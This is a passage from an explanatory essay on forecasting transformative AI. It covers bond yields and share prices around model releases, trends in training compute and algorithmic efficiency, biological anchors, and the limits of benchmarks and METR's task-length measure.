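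They then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes the pattern less likely to be a coincidence, but it also makes the direction harder to explain, because faster progress went with lower yields.

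In a simple model like the one Chow and colleagues used, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields over all 30 releases, expected annual growth would have had to fall by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. A fall of 2.93 points is possible only if investors initially put that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which in the model would have added almost three points to real rates before the first release. That is very hard to reconcile with the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find their figures surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

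The people who set bond prices may not be the people who get rich from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which automating most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% while the real return on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. In a model like this, the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while everyone else, worried about their wages, buys safe bonds. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presented a model in which rates rise before the technology arrives, because people compete for the wealth that will determine who controls the AI systems. Small changes in how a model distributes the gains can evidently reverse its prediction about interest rates.

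The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes another explanation, that growth from AI would help the American government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer. If this were the main reason, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that.

The market's response may also depend on whether a model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose after the release of open models and fell after the release of closed ones. The main models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample were all closed, so their results may not capture the market's response to open models.

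Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. By "transformative" they mean having a large and lasting effect on living standards, which needn't amount to another industrial revolution. An investor who expected AI only to lower inflation a little might also buy bonds after an impressive release. Their study is therefore better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than that they expect it to transform the world. It also weakens the argument that low yields show investors expect little from AI, because good AI news may itself lower yields.

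### Would investors act on a correct belief?

The argument also assumes that a correct belief about AI would show up in prices. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. If long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, some investors would probably bet against US government bonds, since Chow and colleagues estimate that they could make about $1 trillion by doing so.

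One reader of their post replied that a market can only reflect what traders think about, and that most traders have never estimated the probability of transformative AI. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm whose staff do know about these arguments, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. A third answered that ignoring a trillion-dollar opportunity is as surprising as misjudging it. But a trader who bets too early can run out of money before other traders come to agree with her, so even a large pricing error is hard to profit from.

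Readers also argued about the Covid-19 pandemic. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some people on the same forum had started preparing. One commenter replied that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for early evidence that the virus was spreading abroad. Either way, investors were late by weeks at most. Transformative AI has been a public topic for years, so a similar delay wouldn't explain low yields, although the pandemic was a much more familiar kind of event.

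Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can bet that bond prices will fall, but she will profit in time to spend the money only if other investors come to share her view before the extinction. Chow and colleagues reply that she could borrow instead. Suppose she sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. She expects to repay $5 on average, and she can spend the $10 now whether or not anyone else ever agrees with her. This works in theory, but few people can borrow for thirty years at anything like the government's rate. If she is wrong, she also has to repay the whole loan out of an ordinary income.

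One objection is that interest rates might not rise if only a few people gain from AI. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to save less should dominate, and that 30% growth would have to benefit most people anyway. Both points are reasonable but uncertain. Rich households tend to save a larger share of what they have, so making them richer could increase total savings and lower interest rates. The objection also applies only if AI goes well, since extinction would affect everyone.

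Many things besides AI affect interest rates, including government borrowing, which raises them, and ageing populations, which lower them. A Reuters columnist argues that heavy spending on AI infrastructure may now be raising them too, though companies could spend that money without AI ever becoming transformative. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity and expects AI to push it up too. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Chow and colleagues say that 30% growth would outweigh all the other influences. It probably would if investors were confident it was coming, but a 10% chance of it by 2043 would add only half a percentage point to rates,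 less than the unexplained rise since 2020.

These disagreements mostly determine how far low yields should move a forecast. In an example with invented numbers, two readers both start with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2035.

| | Reader who trusts markets | Reader who doubts them |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect it, if it is coming by 2035 | 70% | 30% |
| Investors expect it, if it isn't | 10% | 10% |
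| Yields are low, if investors expect it | 5% | 40% |
| Yields are low, if they don't | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of low yields | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| New forecast | 9% | 18% |

The findings on model releases support the 40% in the doubter's column over the 5%, because they suggest investors could expect a lot from AI without driving yields up. With that figure, low yields are modest evidence for longer timelines. They are better evidence of what investors believe than of whether those beliefs are right.

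### Share prices

High share prices might seem a more natural sign that investors expect transformative AI. They are harder to interpret, because the growth that raises future profits also raises interest rates, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. For a share whose dividends grow steadily, and ignoring risk, the price is:

price = next year's dividend / (interest rate − dividend growth)

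Suppose dividends grow as fast as the whole economy. With logarithmic utility and no risk of extinction, the interest rate equals the rate of impatience plus the growth rate. Growth then cancels out of the share price, so with 1% impatience a share costs 100 times its dividend whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. Logarithmic utility sets aversion to uneven consumption at 1. If it is 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to about 3. If it is below 1, faster growth raises the price. A lasting 20% risk of extinction per decade would lower the price in the logarithmic case from 100 times the dividend to about 31. Share prices could therefore rise or fall if investors come to expect an AI boom, and a fall could also mean that they expect extinction.

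In Maresca's model with falling interest rates, the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding shares rises from 6% a year to more than 20%, which would hold share prices down even in a boom. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern around AI model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, even when they separated good news from bad.

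An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, but its value alone can't show how likely investors think that is. A company worth $1 trillion that pays no dividends must be worth about $2.6 trillion in ten years to give investors a return of 10% a year. If companies then sell for 25 times their yearly profit, it would need to earn about $104 billion a year, which a very successful software company could do without transforming the economy. The same $1 trillion valuation also fits a 10% chance that the company becomes worth $26 trillion and a 90% chance that it becomes worthless, because the price depends on the chance of success multiplied by its size.

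Some investors may even buy AI shares as insurance against AI. A programmer who thinks it might take her job could pay more for them than the expected return alone would justify. A low valuation is just as hard to interpret. The makers of transformative AI could earn only ordinary returns if competition passed most of the benefits on to customers or governments taxed the profits away.

Valuations also overlap with other evidence, because investors base much of a company's value on its revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies would be this valuable 80% of the time if transformative AI were coming by 2035 and 50% of the time if it weren't. That likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise a 20% forecast to 29%. But if a reader's 20% forecast already accounts for fast revenue growth, the same valuations might be 85% likely in the first case and 75% likely in the second, which would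 raise her forecast only to 22%.

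## Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

The computing power used to train a model is more direct evidence about the technology than share prices, which reflect what investors think AI companies will earn. Developers have repeatedly made better models by using more computing power, and the amount used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Training methods have improved too, so reaching the same performance now takes less computing power. People who argue for short timelines often multiply these two trends and extrapolate the product. To get a date, they also need to estimate how much computing power transformative AI requires, and that estimate is the weakest part of the argument.

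### What more computing power buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss, and the loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build on the standard formula for this pattern, which is known as a scaling law:

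loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

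The returns to more compute are reliable but small. In the small models trained for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study with different data found an exponent of −0.154, which means halving takes about 90 times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these are poor returns. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he argues that progress will stall fairly soon unless new models speed up research or somebody finds another way to scale.

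A lower loss also doesn't show whether a model can run a laboratory or do a company's accounts. Benchmark scores are slightly better evidence of such abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model, and found that the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Its central estimate implies that five times the compute adds 0.27 points, about a quarter of the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Compute figures can't show whether higher benchmark scores mean that AI can do more of the world's work.

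### Five times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000x in total. Epoch AI estimates the compute behind each notable model, keeps the language models that ranked in the top five when they came out, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute. The version of this fit in its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The result doesn't depend much on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tried four different groups and recommended 4x to 5x a year for all of them.

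The trend describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The record also includes very little about 2026. The largest training run on record is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. There are no published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

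A run of that size was at least physically possible. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so running the whole site for 100 days at 40% of its top speed would give about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Staying on trend would have meant using most of Colossus 2 to train one model for about three months.

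Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) fills part of the gap with estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. But a company can double its total without making its largest training run any bigger.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less training compute to reach the same performance. If a level of performance took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 5 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has doubled. Researchers can rarely afford to rerun old methods at modern scale, so they mostly infer the rate of improvement from existing models.

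Ho and colleagues (2024) studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each predicted standard collections of text. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, growing by a constant percentage each year, and looked for the percentage that best fitted the scores. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. The 95% interval for that gain was about 1.8x to 6x, and a later calculation with updated data widened it to 1.5x to 64x. They also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

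The 2025 study works from benchmark scores, with this formula:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much compute helps when the method stays the same, and b measures how good the method is. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same method. The average slope was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

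The estimate of algorithmic progress depends almost entirely on k, which describes how much extra compute improves a model. If extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Using k from two of the Llama families gives efficiency gains of 4x and 5x a year, while using k from the third gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

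In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher takes a simpler approach. For each of several benchmark scores, he measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year. A weighted average gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x. His guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

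The 60x average depends heavily on one of his score levels, where six models released within seven months imply a gain of about 30,000x a year. Without that level, and with his other weights unchanged, the average drops from 57x to about 25x, while the median hardly changes.

Readers of the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised other problems. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Reasoning models also reach a given score with less training partly because they use more compute each time they run. But one of the main critics agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. When they and Scher compared forecasts for matching the score of one recent DeepSeek model, both thought the compute needed would probably fall about 13-fold within a year.

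### Why the estimates differ

The 3x figure stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. The 6x figure is based on benchmark scores, so it includes some of these later improvements.

Scher's figures are higher mainly because they measure how companies catch up to a score that another company has already reached. Competitors then know that the score is possible and can train their own models on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities while using 3% of the compute that had gone into the original. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold if only the small model's training is counted, but the large model had to be trained first.

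All these estimates also count better data as better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive effect, and that better data matters far more than most of them.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, better data and recipes raised compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, well below the other estimates. Some improvements may help only larger models, and the experiment left out synthetic data, newly collected data and training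 to reason. Patel and Han also tested the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice.

The share of progress that comes from data matters for forecasts because most of the data sets in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and developers can't keep improving the selection indefinitely. If synthetic data doesn't work well enough, this source of progress will run out.

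| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3x | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6x (1x to 50x) | Benchmark scores of leading models |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Catching up with an existing score, 2023–2025 |

Anson Ho, who worked on both of Epoch AI's studies, now guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10x a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that these numbers might change from day to day. Forecasters who use a single figure without a range overstate how much they know.

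### Efficiency gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements in method save a different proportion of compute in large models than in small ones, so efficiency is not a separate trend from compute.

The researchers first took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 implies a factor of 352.

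Developers also learned to divide compute better between parameters and data, which improved efficiency by another 3.7x at that scale. All other improvements combined contributed 2.6x. Multiplied together, the gains between 2012 and 2023 come to about 3,400x, compared with the 22,000x that the 3x-a-year trend implies. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the two changes that matter more in larger models.

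A developer could therefore appear to make steady progress without inventing anything. If it used the same modern recipe every year and only made the training runs bigger, the recipe's efficiency would rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. If this explains most of the historical trend, efficiency gains will slow when growth in compute slows.

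The experiments are too small to be conclusive. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions for 2023 rest on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Models have also kept improving over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

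Compute can also drive efficiency through the experiments it lets researchers run. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, since people found them by trial and error.

### Falling prices are a different measure

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for AI at the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. People sometimes use falling prices as a measure of efficiency, but prices can fall without better algorithms when chips get cheaper or competition forces companies to accept smaller profits.

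If algorithms become 3x more efficient, chips deliver 1.5x as much per dollar and competition halves the ratio of price to cost, the price of using a model falls ninefold, but better algorithms account for only a threefold drop. A study quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tried to isolate the algorithmic gain by looking only at open models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3x a year.

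This happens to match the 2024 estimate for training, but it doesn't independently confirm it. Price per token mostly reflects the cost of running a model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

### Effective compute over three years

Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years. Over the same period, effective compute grows 3,375-fold if efficiency improves 3x a year, and 27,000-fold if it improves 6x a year.

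The table also includes slower growth rates. Training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, so training compute would grow about 3.6x a year if runs stopped getting longer. The last row assumes that training compute grows only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

| Growth of training compute | No efficiency gain | 3x a year | 6x a year |
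|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 125x | 3,375x | 27,000x |
| 3.6x a year | 47x | 1,260x | 10,100x |
| 2.5x a year | 16x | 422x | 3,375x |

Halving compute growth and doubling efficiency growth cancel out exactly, but efficiency growth is uncertain by much more than a factor of two. The 2025 study's full range of 1x to 50x a year would put the first row anywhere from 125x to nearly 16 million x.

These numbers sound more dramatic than the improvements they represent. With the 2025 study's average value for k, a 3,375-fold increase in effective compute adds about 1.4 points to a model's forecast score, or 1.3 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A 27,000-fold increase is eight times as large but adds only modestly more, at 1.7 points, or 1.6 times that gap.

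Multiplying is valid only if the efficiency gain doesn't depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it does, which makes the lower rows of the table too optimistic. Researchers measured the 3x and the 6x while compute was growing quickly, and both would probably fall if that growth slowed.

Catch-up rates don't belong in the calculation. Using 60x would give a 27-million-fold increase in three years, but distillation mostly lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, and is weak evidence of how quickly the best models will improve.

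Separate improvements can also overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than the product of their individual gains. In Patel and Han's experiment, 12x from data and 3.7x from recipes would multiply to 44x, but the two together gave only about 15x over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9x, where multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7x. A forecaster who multiplies published improvements together will therefore get a number that is much too high.

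### From effective compute to a date

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute contains no date for transformative AI. For that, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how much is enough:

years = log(compute needed / compute now) / log(yearly growth)

If transformative AI needs a million times today's effective compute, it arrives in about five years if growth is 15x a year (5 × 3) and about four if growth is 30x. If it needs a trillion times as much, it takes about ten years at 15x and eight at 30x. In this example, changing the assumption about how much effective compute is needed moves the date by four or five years, compared with one or two for the dispute over efficiency.

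In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI from biology, a method that became known as biological anchors. Her low anchor was the compute a person uses while growing up. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a person aged about 32, who has lived for a billion seconds, has used 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what they know. Her high anchor was the compute used by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other anchors in between were based on training a neural network about as capable as a brain. She weighted the anchors, then worked out when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much compute, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

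That date now looks too late, even to her. Epoch AI says her latest estimate is probably somewhere in the 2030s. It also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that the original forecast may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She chose a cautious figure for that progress partly because researchers might be improving mostly at the things they measure, which is still a reasonable worry. But differences in the rate compound, so over 20 years efficiency improves a thousandfold if it doubles every two years and a billionfold if it doubles every eight months.

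Nobody has shown that the compute needed for transformative AI has to be near any of the anchors. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the human-lifetime anchor, and the world has not gone through another industrial revolution, so that anchor was too low, at least for today's methods. The evolution anchor may be far too high, since engineers don't have to repeat evolution's mistakes.

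Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* instead uses scaling laws to estimate how much training compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its work from a person's. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, because a model might do useful work without imitating people that closely. It therefore moves its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The adjustment is a matter of judgement, and with growth of 15x a year, this hundredfold reduction brings the date forward by about 20 months.

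A forecaster can also spread her probability over a wide range of possible compute requirements. If she thinks the requirement with today's methods is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, then three years of growth at 15x a year covers about 3.5 of the 14 steps, which gives a 25% chance of crossing the threshold. At 30x a year the chance is 32%. If she thinks the range ends at 10³⁴, the chance at 15x a year is 50%. If she also gives even odds that no amount of compute would be enough without some new idea, each of these figures halves. People who agree about the trends can therefore reasonably end up at 12% or at 50%.

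### Money, chips and power

Training costs have been rising 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending on AI chips has grown more slowly. The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7x a year.

The largest training runs' share of the industry's resources is therefore doubling every year, whether measured in dollars or computing power. If the largest run used 1% of the total, the largest run six years later would use 64%. Growth of 5x a year can't last much beyond that point unless the supply of chips starts growing faster.

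Over the next few years, leading developers still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A company with 12.5% could double its share three times before it had everything, but competitors would want chips too, so it would reach its limit sooner. Supply can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Those shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than Colossus 2, though one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

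Developers will probably stop making training runs longer before they run out of chips. Beyond about nine months, it makes more sense to start later with better hardware and methods. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would need enough data center capacity to run them.

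Electricity has been less of a constraint than the growth of compute suggests. The power needed to train a leading model doubles every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, while compute grows about fourfold. Chips have become 12 times more efficient over ten years, less precise arithmetic has cut the power needed by a factor of 8, and spreading the work over longer runs has cut it by a factor of 4. The savings from longer runs will end when runs stop getting longer, and arithmetic can't become less precise forever.

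A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will train models in 2028 are already under construction or about to be. This makes computing power unusually easy to forecast in the near term. The largest upcoming site, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times what Colossus 2 has now. That is a growth rate of a little over 2x a year. To keep training compute growing at 5x a year, developers would have to connect several sites or devote a larger share of each one to a single run.

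Epoch AI still thinks the trends can continue through 2030. That seems possible, but by then developers would have to spend a very large share of their resources on single models.

### Will progress slow after 2027?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord predicted some slowing of AI progress in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He bases this on the sources of recent gains. Since late 2024, developers have relied less on pre-training and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They have also let models work for longer on each question.

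Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand because it used little compute at first. Early in 2026, Ord thought developers could increase it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.1, that increase raises the total cost from 1.1 to 2 units, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, and the one after that from 11 to 101. From then on, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by nearly ten. Ord adds that this kind of training works best on problems whose answers a computer can check.

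He is also worried about the cost of running the models. In posts listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he claims that AI agents can do longer and longer tasks, but that the cost of doing them may be growing even faster. A company pays to train a model once and can spread that expense over millions of users, but somebody has to pay for thinking time on every task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive this year may soon be affordable. It also says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since the first reasoning models.

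Both can be right, because falling costs will help existing abilities spread through the economy but don't guarantee that the next advance will be affordable when it arrives. How much that matters depends on the task. A law firm won't pay $100,000 for an answer it can get from a junior lawyer for $500, but an AI company might pay that much for a better training method. Ord's argument therefore counts more against rapid automation of ordinary jobs than against AI that speeds up AI research. METR also attributed Anthropic's recent speed-up mostly to AI, so slower growth in compute might not immediately slow progress at the company.

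Since compute has grown at roughly this pace for more than a decade, another year of it should be expected. Suppose the growth has an 80% chance of continuing through 2028 if transformative AI arrives by 2035, and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Continued growth would then raise a 20% forecast of transformative AI by 2035 to 23.5%, while a stop would lower it to 12.5%, because developers would need more help from better methods in the remaining years. Outsiders could make either update only once they knew whether growth had continued, which might take a year or more without published figures for the largest training runs.

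## Benchmark scores and task length

Computing power is only an input, so forecasters also need evidence of what models can do with it, and most of that evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark score measures how often one model passed a fixed set of tasks, under one marking rule and with particular supporting software. Forecasters usually want to know whether AI could do the work of a programmer, a researcher or an accountant, and there are several reasons a good score can fail to show that.

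### From a score to real work

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. Language models learn from web text, and benchmark questions often end up on the web, a problem that researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve half the questions in a test on its own but remembers the answers to 40% of all the questions. It gets that 40% right, plus half of the remaining 60%, so it scores 70% instead of 50%.

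The grading may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

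Each of these faults makes the other worse. The 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If their tests accepted only the original fixes, even an excellent programmer who had never seen those fixes would score at most 84%. Near the top of the scale, a model might therefore score higher because it remembers more fixes, not because it programs better.

A score also depends on the harness, or scaffolding, the software that presents the task to the model, stores its notes and lets it use tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has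 available.

The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with the 30% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July, because comparing 99.9% with 30% would credit the model with improvements in the harness, the software around it. But a company that wanted to automate a job would use the best harness available, so the 99.9% may be the better measure of what the whole system can do, provided the harness also helps outside the test. Someone who read about the two scores in different articles could easily mistake the 37-point gap between them for progress.

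Once a score reaches 99.9%, the next model can't do noticeably better. ARC-AGI-3 reached this point, called saturation, about six months after March, when the best model had scored only 0.5%. Scores also distort progress before saturation. In the usual statistical model of a test, an improvement that takes a model from 50% to 88% would take a weaker model from 1% to 7% and a stronger one from 95% to just over 99%. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in benchmark score can reflect a very large gain in capability, or the reverse.

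The last problem, which Naam criticizes, is that benchmarks are biased towards tasks that are easy to mark. Programmers have to read a fix and maintain it for years, so they judge it on more than whether it passes the tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If that share held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept about 40% of its fixes.

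### One score from many benchmarks

A capabilities index avoids relying on any single test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, using the same kind of formula that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the recorded results at once.

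Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2, and a is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If a newer model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, its capability must be 3. The index can therefore rank the two models even if developers stopped using the easy benchmark years ago, as long as enough other models have been tested on both.

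Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gain is the difference between those two models. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

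An index reduces the effect of one faulty or leaked test, but it can't correct a bias that its benchmarks share. If nearly all of them consist of easily marked questions, the index measures progress on that kind of question. No score on the index marks the point at which AI can do a particular job either, so a forecaster who extends the line to 200 still has to explain what a model with that score could do.

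### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, using a 50% success rate.

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software. The version in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. The previous version had 170 tasks, with 14 that long.
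2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, it estimates a time.
3. A model attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.
5. The horizon is the task length at which this curve reaches 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

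METR then plots the horizons of many models against their release dates and fits a line to the logarithms, which gives a doubling time. The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, and it can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^k)

The exponent k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84. The curve then implies that the model has a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and is 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

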